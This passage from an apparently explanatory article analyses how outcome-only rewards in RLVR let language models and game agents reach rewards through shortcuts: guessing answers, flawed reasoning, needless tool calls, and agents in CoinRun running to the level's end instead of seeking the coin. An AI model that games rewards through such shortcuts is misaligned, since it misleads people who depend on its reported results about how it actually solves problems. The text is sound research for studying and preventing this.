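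$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait spreads if the solutions that have it tend to become more likely. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the text stays the same, such as activity inside the network.)

The result for $a$ and $b$ is a special case. Suppose an update multiplies each solution's probability by $1 + \eta(r - \mu)$, where $r$ is its reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. The change in the share of valid reasoning is then $\eta$ times the covariance of validity with reward:

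$$\Delta p = \eta\, p(1-p)(a-b)$$

With the original numbers this is $0.136\eta$. For the shortcut that works half the time, the initial change is $0.05 \times 0.28 \times \eta = 0.014\eta$, which is also positive. Under such an update, any trait that covaries with reward becomes more common, whether or not it helps to earn the reward. Wen and colleagues make a related point by replacing "valid" and "invalid" in their theorem with "long" and "short". If longer traces lead to right answers more often, GRPO makes longer traces more likely, and they use this to explain why traces grew during DeepSeek's training run.

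Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options each. Each question came with a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." Only the right answer earned a reward. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, they tested the models with suggestions that were always wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong ones. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or without suggestions, showed almost no tendency to follow them.

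Comparison with the mean would explain this split if the model was initially poor at the arithmetic. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion beats guessing when the suggestion is right half the time, but not when it is right a quarter of the time. The reward was accurate throughout.

The equation matched the measured change in suggestion-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 0 means the suggestion has no effect and 1 means the model always copies it. But computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can account for a change only after it has happened. The covariance can also change sign during training, as it does for the 50% shortcut once the mean reward passes 0.50.

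## Answers that can be guessed

The guess rate of 5% in the earlier example suits a problem with many possible answers. On a yes/no question, invalid reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time. If 20% of solutions are still valid and 90% of those are right, increasing $b$ from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the mean reward from 0.22 to 0.58. The average advantage of valid solutions falls from 0.68 to 0.32, and that of invalid ones rises from −0.17 to −0.08. False positives make up 69% of rewarded solutions, up from 18%.

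Training still favors valid reasoning on average, because $a$ is larger than $b$, but each comparison is less informative. Suppose a model writes one valid and one invalid solution to the same question. At a guess rate of 5%, only the valid solution earns the reward in about 86% of such pairs, and 14% are ties. At 50%, only the valid solution earns it in 45% of pairs, only the invalid one does in 5%, and the other half are ties. Adding yes/no questions from other fields would not change these numbers, so varying the subject matter does not establish Premise 1, which depends on what the questions ask for.

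### Answer entropy

The guess rate depends partly on how many answers are plausible, and answer entropy measures this. If answer $i$ occurs with probability $q_i$ across a set of problems, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The answers to a balanced set of yes/no questions have an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely options have 2 bits. If the entropy is $H$ bits, a policy that always gives the most common answer is right with a probability of at least $2^{-H}$. Low entropy therefore guarantees a high guess rate, but the guess rate can also be high when entropy is high. Suppose 30% of the answers in a dataset are 0 and the rest are spread evenly over 700 other numbers. The entropy is 7.5 bits, the same as for about 180 equally likely answers, yet always answering 0 earns the reward 30% of the time.

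Answers that are small whole numbers are often easier to guess than their range suggests. An increasing subsequence is a selection of numbers from a list, kept in their original order, in which each number is larger than the one before. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the longest is 335, 452, 606, which has length 3. For ten different numbers in random order, the length can be anything from 1 to 10, but it is 4 in 44% of cases and 5 in another 30%. The table compares this task with tasks that have other forms of answer. Its last two columns use the earlier values of $p$ and $a$, and assume that invalid solutions reach the correct answer as often as the best blind guess.

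| Answer required | Entropy (bits) | Best blind guess | Average advantage of valid solutions | False positives among rewarded solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1.0 | 50% | 0.32 | 69% |
| Length of the longest increasing subsequence of ten numbers | 1.9 | 44% | 0.37 | 66% |
| One of four options | 2.0 | 25% | 0.52 | 53% |
| One of ten options | 3.3 | 10% | 0.64 | 31% |
| A whole number from 0 to 999, all equally likely | 10.0 | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.4% |

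A model can also improve its guesses using simple features of the problem. Longer lists tend to contain longer increasing subsequences, so the length of a list helps a model guess the answer. When candidate answers are easy to test, a model can try many of them before it answers, so even very high entropy offers little protection against guessing.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models judged whether each solution had replaced the essential step with a guess, a search or a formula asserted from memory. The share of right answers that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had marked in a test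 sample, so the true shares are probably higher. Answers that are whole numbers or names seemed easier to search for than formulas, though Ren and colleagues call this only suggestive.

Some of these shortcuts are valid methods. In one problem, the task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied primes together until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves the answer is right.

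In a rough comparison based on their figures, Gemini's shortcut solutions had the right answer about 26% of the time, and its other solutions, including failed derivations, about 47%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were about 43% and 42%. Training on these problems with rewards only for correct answers would therefore make Gemini use shortcuts less often and have almost no effect on how often Claude used them. This is an extrapolation, since Ren and colleagues tested finished models and didn't train any.

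### Multiple-choice questions

The number of options sets the guess rate only for a model that picks at random. A model with flawed reasoning may still recognize that some options are absurd. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, a team centered on Shanghai AI Laboratory, combine the two effects in one formula:

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

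Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the model's systematic preference for the right option despite flawed reasoning. This preference rises when the wrong options, called distractors, are absurd and falls when they match a common mistake.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. The guess rate is 35% both with ten options and weak distractors ($s = 0.6$) and with two options and a strong distractor ($s = 0.2$). A tempting wrong option can therefore lower the guess rate as much as eight additional weak ones, and it can bring the rate on a two-option question well below 50%.

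To test the effect of $n$, Guo and colleagues took about 9,400 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. They made versions with 2, 4, 6 and 8 options by removing distractors at random, trained two small models on each version, and tested every trained model on all five versions.

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, ten-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, average of five tests | Qwen2-7B, ten-option test | Qwen2-7B, average of five tests |
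|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.4% | 63.1% | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% | 59.2% |
| 6 | 57.9% | 66.1% | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| 8 | 58.2% | 65.9% | 48.4% | 57.2% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 65.8% | 50.1% | 58.8% |

They conclude that the number of options matters less than people assume, and that models do best when training and test questions have the same number. On the ten-option test, where lucky guesses help least, training with more options does look better. But part of that gap comes from a preference for certain letters rather than from reasoning. When the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to J, the models trained on two options chose A and B far too often. The answer had always been A or B during training, so this habit was never penalized. For both models, training on an equal mix of all five versions came within half a point of the best single version, a small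 example of variety removing a superficial habit.

Guo and colleagues then kept two options and varied the distractor. They measured a distractor's strength by sampling eight answers from a model and counting how many matched it. On the ten-option test, Qwen scored 39.9% after training with the weakest distractor, 46.7% with a random one and 47.0% with the strongest. Llama scored 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%, in the same order. With weak distractors, the models soon got many questions right on every attempt, and their responses became shorter.

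They conclude from these runs that the quality of distractors matters more than their number. The Qwen results support this, since the difference between the weakest and the strongest distractor (7.1 points) is about twice the difference between training with two and with ten options (3.4 points). For Llama, the number of options made the larger difference (6.2 points, compared with 3.9 for distractor strength). Test accuracy also doesn't show how the models reasoned. A separate check came closer by using a language model, with human verification, to find right answers that followed from flawed reasoning. Moving from two to ten options reduced these from 24.1% to 9.5% of responses, and improving the distractors on a different set of questions reduced them from 26.0% to 11.0%. On this measure, quality and number had about the same effect.

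Iterative distractor curation improves distractors by having a language model propose new wrong options. The model that is about to be trained then answers the question, and the procedure keeps the wrong options that this model chooses. Once there are enough of these, the procedure tries to replace the weakest with one that the model is more likely to choose. Seven rounds on about 10,000 medical questions took an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the reinforcement learning. Some proposed options are actually correct, such as "vitamin B1" where the answer is thiamine, so a separate check has to remove them.

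The table gives average accuracy on five medical tests:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Rewritten as open questions by a language model | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Curated distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points that Guo and colleagues emphasize are over the untrained models. Compared with ordinary RLVR on the original options, curation adds 1.7 and 2.5 points. They also report averages over three runs, but the figures labeled as ordinary RLVR there match the untrained models, so they don't show how stable the gain over ordinary RLVR is. In a further experiment on legal questions, also averaged over three runs, curation added 2.7 points over ordinary RLVR, but the test had only about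 100 questions.

### Right lengths and wrong sequences

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used two tasks to test what a model learns when the reward checks only an answer that is a small number. In activity scheduling, the model receives a table of start and finish times and has to select as many activities as possible without any overlap. A simple method that always works is to sort the activities by finish time, go down the list, and keep each one that doesn't overlap with the last one kept. The other task was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The usual method is to find, for each number in turn, the longest increasing subsequence that ends with it.

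A program generated 2,000 instances of each task, with 5 to 16 rows, and kept only instances with exactly one best selection. This let Alam and Rastogi check both the selected rows and their number. Training and test instances had different numbers of rows, so a model could not do well by remembering particular tables. The prompt asked for both the rows and their number, but at first the reward depended only on the number. After training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, Alam and Rastogi sampled 256 responses to each test instance and scored the most common one.

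After training, the model's most common number was right for about 68% of activity scheduling instances, up from 24%. Its most common selection of rows was right for 34%, up from 0.4%, even though the reward never checked the rows. The untrained model's pass@256 on the number was already close to 100%, so that measure could show little improvement.

On increasing subsequences, by contrast, the same reward led the model to stop writing out its reasoning within a few updates and give only its answers. The numbers became more accurate, but the rows were still mostly wrong. Alam and Rastogi then gave a tenth of the reward for correct formatting, which kept the responses long. Nearly all the responses now contained Python code, compared with 35% before training, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer. The selections were no better than before.

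To find out what the answers depended on, they trained a random forest to predict the length the model would give from simple features of the list. These included how many numbers the list had, how widely they were spread, how often a number was larger than the one before, and the results of some crude rules for building an increasing subsequence. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. $R^2$ was about zero for the untrained model and 0.74 after training on the number alone. The predictions were off by 0.27 on average.

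This fits a model that estimates the length from the general look of the list, but the $R^2$ does not prove it. The same features would also predict the answers of a model that solved every list properly, because good estimates are close to the true length. Models trained on the full selection had even higher values, 0.78 and 0.84. The wrong rows are better evidence, though not conclusive, because the usual method finds the length first and needs extra bookkeeping to recover the rows. But a model that carried out the method reliably would get the length right, and this one got it wrong on more than a third of the test lists.

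Alam and Rastogi next rewarded the selected rows. One version gave credit only for the exact selection, and the other gave partial credit for a correct beginning. On activity scheduling, the most common selection was right for 72% and 71% of instances, respectively, compared with 34% when the reward checked only the number. On increasing subsequences, it was right for 42% and 40%, up from about 8%. Accuracy on the number also rose, from 68% to 74% and 75% on activity scheduling and from 58% to 63% and 70% on increasing subsequences. Guessing the rows is far less likely to succeed than guessing their number. Even if the length is known to be 4, there are 210 ways to choose four rows from ten.

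Making answers harder to guess did not make the models follow the standard method. In activity scheduling, responses often began with a list of activities supposedly sorted by finish time. Even the models trained on selections got this list entirely right only about 2% of the time, so most of their correct schedules can't have come from it. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the sorting alone, the model gave the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Rewarding the number, the selection and the sorting equally brought accuracy back to the level reached with the selection reward but didn't improve the sorting.

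### Making answers harder to guess

One way to reduce guessing on multiple-choice questions is to remove the options. *FEVO* (2025), a project that trained language models for finance, converted its multiple-choice questions into open ones because a model could guess the right option without knowing how to solve the problem. One question could yield several open ones, each based on a different option. However, a rewritten question may have no valid answer, so the questions need another round of filtering. Some questions, such as those that ask which option fits best, make no sense without their options.

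In the medical comparison above, Llama scored about a point higher after training on open questions than on the original options, while Qwen showed no gain. Most of the tests were multiple choice, which put training on open questions at somewhat of a disadvantage. On the one test with short answers, Llama did better after training on the open questions (78.8%) than on curated distractors (77.6%).

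Developers can also drop questions that are easy to guess. *Kimi k1.5* removes a question if any of eight guesses made without written reasoning is right, and reports that this caught most of the easy-to-guess questions. If the guesses are independent and each is right with probability $g$, a question survives the filter with probability $(1-g)^8$. This is 10% when one guess in four is right, 43% when one in ten is right and 92% when one in a hundred is right.

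Such a filter works badly when the answers are small numbers. With the lists of ten numbers, if the model's eight guesses vary, they will cover most of the plausible lengths, and the filter will discard nearly every list. If the model guesses 4 each time, the filter removes only the lists whose answer is 4. Always answering 5 would then be right for 54% of the remaining lists, which is better than the best blind guess before filtering.

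Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader filter. The company started with over a million mathematics and science questions. It removed yes/no and multiple-choice questions, questions whose wording suggests a short list of candidates, and questions with few possible answers, such as the rank of a matrix. It also removed questions whose answer is unusually common in the collection, such as 0, 1 or π, and those that a memorized formula would answer. The company is concerned that guessable questions teach a model to guess within its reasoning trace, so that it gains little from reasoning for longer. The shorter responses after training on weak distractors and on subsequence lengths are consistent with this concern.

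A developer who filters problems to satisfy premise 1 may lose some of the variety that premise 2 needs. Reflection AI also dropped proofs and multi-part questions because its verifiers could not grade them reliably. The company made up for part of this loss by generating new questions from 38 areas of university mathematics. It had a model revise any question that the model could solve with a one- or two-line shortcut.

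It also turned requests for derivations into questions with short answers. For example, it replaced "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" with a question asking for the moment of inertia. The new question is easier to check, which makes the reward more reliable. But the formula is in introductory physics textbooks, so a model can earn the reward by recalling it, without the reasoning that the derivation required.

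The other approach is to ask for more of the solution, as Alam and Rastogi did with the selected rows. Even yes/no questions can be made hard to guess by grouping them. If a model must answer ten independent questions correctly to earn a single reward, the chance of success by coin flips falls from 50% to 0.1%. But valid reasoning that gets each question right 90% of the time gets all ten right only 35% of the time, so it also earns the reward less often. Asking for a full selection can also make verification harder. Alam and Rastogi could compare the selection with a key because every instance had exactly one best selection. Where several are equally good, the verifier has to check the selection itself.

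Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, went further and had a judge compare each response with a complete reference solution. Their model answered questions about images. In a picture of four horses, it missed one, invented another that was supposedly half hidden by a fence, and so counted four. Over one pass through the training questions, about 20,600 of 230,000 responses (8.9%) reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They made up about 15% of the responses that a check of the answer alone would have rewarded.

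Reference solutions helped the judge find such errors. A judge with 32 billion parameters rejected 50% of a set of flawed responses when it had only the correct final answer, and 82% when it had a full solution. The second figure is probably too high, because the set consisted of responses that this judge had already rejected when given the full solution. But the trained model also did better when the judge had full solutions, averaging 66.7% over eight tests, compared with 64.7% when the judge had only the final answers.

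The judge was four times the size of the model being trained and had to process every response. The reference solutions also came from a language model, and Lu and colleagues suspect that some of them were poor.

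## Which kinds of variety expose a shortcut

Variety works against a shortcut only if it adds training problems that the shortcut gets wrong. For example, a model that ignores carries still earns full reward on sums that have none. Using longer numbers makes the answers harder to guess, but the model's reward falls only when the training set includes sums with carries.

A shortcut that gets no reward on the distinguishing problems has an average reward of $1-d$, where $d$ is again their share of the training set. This is $d$ less than the average reward of a model that carries out the intended procedure perfectly. When $d$ is zero, the two get the same average reward however many problems there are. If the shortcut gets a fraction $g$ of the distinguishing problems right by luck, the gap shrinks to $d(1-g)$.

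Once $d$ is above zero, the number of problems matters. A small sample can miss rare distinguishing problems. If they make up 0.1% of what a program generates, a random set of 1,000 problems contains none of them 37% of the time, while a set of 10,000 almost always contains some. A larger set also makes exceptions to the shortcut harder to memorize. When $d$ is 2%, a model could follow the shortcut and still earn full reward on 500 problems by memorizing about ten answers, but on 100,000 problems it would have to memorize about 2,000.

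### Five ways to vary a problem

A training set has a separate $d$ for every shortcut, so a set can be varied enough to expose one shortcut and useless against another. Suppose a program writes sums of two three-digit numbers but uses only the digits 0 to 4. No column can add up to more than 8, so $d$ is zero for the shortcut of ignoring carries. The designer could add more instances, widen the range of a parameter, change the wording, change the difficulty or bring in other task families:

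| Kind of variety | Change to the training set | Share of sums that expose the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| More instances | All 15,625 possible sums instead of 1,000 | 0% |
| Wider parameter range | Ten digits in each number instead of three | 0% |
| Wider parameter range | Digits up to 5 instead of 4 | 8% |
| Wider parameter range | Digits up to 9 instead of 4 | 83% |
| Different wording | Stories about stamps and rolls instead of bare numbers | 0% |
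| Different difficulty | Three numbers to add instead of two | 22% |
| Different task families | Sorting problems mixed in with the sums | 0% |

Longer numbers and larger digits both widen the range of numbers, but only larger digits create carries. Raising the largest allowed digit from 4 to 5 adds just one pair that carries, 5 + 5, but this raises $d$ from zero to 8%.

Varying the wording doesn't expose a model that adds without carrying, because that shortcut doesn't depend on wording. If a model instead adds whenever it reads the word "altogether", new wording would help expose the shortcut and new digits would not. Harder problems expose a shortcut only if the added difficulty makes it give a wrong answer. For example, a ten-digit sum without carries is much harder than 7 + 5, but only 7 + 5 exposes the missing carry.

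Sorting problems do not remove the shortcut, because a model can sort correctly and still ignore carries when it adds. Long multiplication might remove it, since it includes sums with carries, but only if the model uses the same routine for those sums as for addition problems.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers studying game-playing agents encountered the difference between these kinds of variety several years before RLVR. Agents were then often tested on the same levels they had trained on, so they could score well by memorizing them. To separate memory from skill, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game whose levels are generated by a program. The character starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

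They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and others on a stream of new levels, about two million in all. The table gives the percentage of levels that agents with two different networks solved:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
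| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The number of training levels needed depends on the network and the game. In a maze game from the same work, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. They also found that agents trained on levels in a fixed order became competent at the first several, but when the order was random, these agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

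More instances helped in these experiments because the shortcut was memorization, and any new level separates agents that memorized a series of moves from agents that can play. In CoinRun, however, the coin was at the far right in every level, including the test levels. An agent that ran to the right end earned the same reward as one that sought the coin on all two million levels, so it was impossible to tell from the 98% score which behavior an agent had learned.

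Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with a coin at the end and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The training levels varied a lot in other respects, and the researchers concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

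Even this test could not distinguish two shortcuts, running right and heading for the end wall, because both produce the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels in which the character could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so two parts of the same agent relied on different features.

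A success rate alone would have hidden much of this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained with the coin at the end did not seek out the coin when it was moved. It still collected the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 56%, because the coin often lies on the way.

### How many distinguishing problems are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets in which a small share of the levels had a randomly placed coin. A share of 2% was enough to make agents far more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. If an agent that runs right still picks up more than half of the moved coins, as in the 2023 study, it loses less than 1% of the total reward at the 2% share. Such a small loss can change what agents learn because running right earns no more than seeking the coin on the other 98% of levels.

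The range of positions matters as well as the share of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of it. In a maze game where a mouse must reach cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a much larger region around one corner before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location, possibly because a small region leaves another good shortcut: going to the corner first and looking for the cheese from there.

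In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect a threshold. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so they assume that it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, with rewards between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal in every level loses at most $d$. If $d \leq \varepsilon$, training can therefore end with that policy and still count as successful. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because they make no assumption about which acceptable policy training is more likely to find.

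In their own maze experiments, the share of levels that separated the cheese from its usual cue ranged from 0.001% to 10%. When the cheese was usually in a corner, agents went to the corner instead of the cheese unless about 10% of the levels put the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of the levels was enough for agents to go to the cheese.

For language models, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a much higher threshold. They used GRPO to train a model that could search the web or run code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which don't. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, an instruction to put the answer inside certain tags. After training, the model searched the web on 23% of a set of mathematics test problems with the cue and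 on 2% of the same problems without it. They then varied how many of the questions with the cue were factual:

| Questions with the cue that were factual | Increase in needless searches due to the cue |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |

Each row comes from a single run of 30 updates, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The mathematics problems with the cue are also weaker evidence against the shortcut than the moved coins were, because a model can search needlessly, ignore the result and still solve the problem without losing any reward. An example that breaks a correlation is a distinguishing problem only if following the shortcut lowers the reward.

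The same experiments show that $d$ doesn't fully determine what a model learns. Yang and colleagues marked the factual questions with different kinds of label. One that looked like a reference to a web index raised needless searches by up to 39 points, while labels that looked like code headers raised them by at most 3.5 points on the same questions. The correlation was perfect in both cases, but the model learned it far more readily when the label already suggested searching.

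### Comparing kinds of variety in language models

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each kind of variety improves performance. Their models acted as agents, using tools to work on software, websites and apps. They defined the loss $L$ as the negative logarithm of the success rate on test tasks and fitted

$$L - L_\infty = K D^{-\alpha}$$

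where $D$ is the amount of one kind of variety, $K$ is a constant and $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ becomes. A larger $\alpha$ means that the rest of the loss falls faster. The last column below converts $\alpha$ into the effect of doubling $D$:

| What increases | Example | $\alpha$ | Fall in the reducible loss when it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Another issue in the same software project | 0.07 | 5% |
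| Tasks | New goals in existing environments | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Structure | A different tool interface or set of rules | 0.28 | 18% |
| Worlds | A software project or app that is new to the model | 0.44 | 26% |

Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. In one comparison, He et al. replaced 64 variants of a single software project with eight variants of each of eight projects, keeping the total at 64 environments. Success on unfamiliar projects rose from 18.0% to 26.1% with the same computing budget.

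*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An eight-billion-parameter model did better on mathematics tests after training on 20,000 synthetic programming problems of four kinds than after training on 25,000 problems from programming contests. The two sets also came from different sources, so the number of kinds may not explain the whole result.

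This ranking resembles the one for addition, where new numbers of the same type had no effect. But both studies measured test success, which shows what transfers to new problems but not whether the model solved them by valid reasoning.

### A causal model of shortcuts

Chen and colleagues derive their case against outcome rewards from a causal model in which three hidden factors produce each problem $X$: the logical structure $C$ that determines the right answer, a superficial feature $S$ and noise. Their central assumption concerns the reward $R$ on the training problems:

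$$R \perp C \mid S$$

Once $S$ is known, $C$ does not help predict the reward. For example, on sums without carries, $S$ could be the result of adding each column separately, and knowing about carries would not improve the prediction because there are none.

A model that represents only $S$ can then do as well in training as one that also represents $C$. Since they also assume that $S$ is much easier to learn, they conclude in their first theorem that training favors an internal representation with no information about $C$ beyond what $S$ provides.

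The theorem depends almost entirely on two assumptions. The first is that $S$ is enough to predict the reward, which corresponds to $d = 0$. Distinguishing problems violate this assumption. The theorem has an approximate version, but it doesn't state how many such problems there can be before it fails. The second assumption is that the shortcut is easier to learn and that training therefore favors it. The argument for variety makes the opposite assumption about simplicity. Chen and colleagues measure ease of learning by the number of examples a network needs when it starts from random parameters. RLVR starts from a pretrained model, which may already be able to carry, so the shortcut could be no easier to learn.

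Their second theorem is the earlier bound $(1-\eta)\,\delta$ on a shortcut's error. They derive it by splitting the expected loss into the loss on problems where the shortcut works (a share $\eta$) and the loss on the rest, then dropping the first part, which cannot be negative. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the training set because the theorem assumes that the model has already converged to the shortcut.

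More varied training data would not raise $\eta$ for a given shortcut, despite its name, "semantic coverage". For example, ignoring carries gives the right answer on 17% of random three-digit sums whatever the model trained on. Variety helps by breaking the assumption of the first theorem, so that training no longer favors that shortcut. The dangerous case is when $d$ is close to zero in training and $1-\eta$ is large in use.

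The experiments with altered rules of arithmetic compared outcome and process supervision without changing how varied the training problems were, so they don't test this account of variety. They do show that using a larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Under outcome supervision, accuracy fell by 29.9 points on the altered problems for a three-billion-parameter model and by 35.6 points for a seven-billion-parameter one.

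### Variety against unknown shortcuts

To add distinguishing problems on purpose, a designer has to think of the shortcut first. A supporter of variety can reply that nobody can list every shortcut in advance, so the best available hedge is to vary the problems as much as possible so that some of them expose unforeseen shortcuts.

A designer can guard against many shortcuts by changing each misleading feature in only a small share of the problems. Suppose the designer identifies 50 features that could mislead a model and changes each one, independently, in 2% of the problems. If each change makes the corresponding shortcut fail, each shortcut has a $d$ of 2%, the share that worked in CoinRun. More than a third of the problems would remain unchanged. The results of He and colleagues also support varying many features, since a new software project changes many at once, including ones that no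 designer selected.

A designer can only randomize the features that seem worth varying. The CoinRun program varied the number of sections in a level, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles, but it always put the coin at the end because that was how the game worked. Adding environments also cannot remove a feature they all share, such as the presence of a grader, which is the case *Physics of RL* raises.

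Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an alternative that selects levels by regret, which is the best reward attainable in a level minus what the agent currently earns there. A shortcut has high regret exactly where it fails, so the method keeps selecting the levels that expose it, without needing a list of shortcuts or giving equal attention to every kind of variation. In training where the cheese was usually in the corner, this method taught agents to seek the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary random selection needed about 10%. The strongest version, which calculated the best attainable reward exactly and also made edited copies of high-regret levels, worked even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

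The method did badly in a game with keys and chests when it had to estimate the best attainable reward from the agent's own past scores, and one version did worse than random selection. Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty, because the best attainable reward is always 1 and regret is therefore the failure rate. However, selecting for a high failure rate also favors problems that are too hard for the model and problems with a wrong answer in the key. And if the program that writes the problems never produces one with a carry, selection by regret cannot supply it. In the maze experiments without any distinguishing levels, the method succeeded only when its edits could create them.

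## Narrow datasets and memorized answers

A model can earn full reward on any fixed set of problems by memorizing the answers. This shortcut has a $d$ of zero however varied the set is, so only a new problem can distinguish it from the intended procedure. A larger set is usually harder to memorize, but not if the problems have leaked, meaning that the pretraining text already contained them and their solutions. The model then starts reinforcement learning with the answers already memorized.

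A narrow set also lets a model learn a template. If every story problem gives its numbers in the same order, the model can learn which two to multiply without following the story. Testing it on problems with new wording would expose this, but changing only the numbers would not. Training on almost any set can also strengthen habits the model already had, such as putting its final answer in a box, which raises test scores without teaching it a new method.

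Leaks in the training problems weaken the pressure toward valid reasoning, and this is hard to notice when the test problems have leaked too, because a model that recalls the answers gets a high score. Three results from 2025, all obtained mainly with Alibaba's Qwen models, show how hard it can be to distinguish reasoning from recall and habit.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on one collection of mathematics problems and varied what earned the reward. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, on which the original model scored 49.4% before training.

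| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer appeared to be wrong, and rewarded that answer.

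The coin flip is the strangest case because it rewards valid and invalid solutions equally often. That makes $a - b$ zero, so the earlier formulas predict no average change in the share of valid reasoning. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Once a probability has moved more than about 20% from its starting value, clipping blocks updates that would move it further but still allows updates that move it back. Updates from random rewards would otherwise cancel out, so the net effect is to move the probability back toward its starting value.

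This pull favors tokens that were already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls the probability down. Clipping can still pull it up if it drops below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, so clipping can pull its probability in either direction.

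The habit of writing Python code as part of the reasoning spread in this way, although the model could not run the code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Other habits were useful too. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers that contained code, the boxed-answer reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500.

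Random and wrong rewards generally brought little improvement or lowered scores on Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this habit or used it badly. Code also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which answered correctly 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Nearly all of that model's improvement from the rewards that helped came from giving up code.

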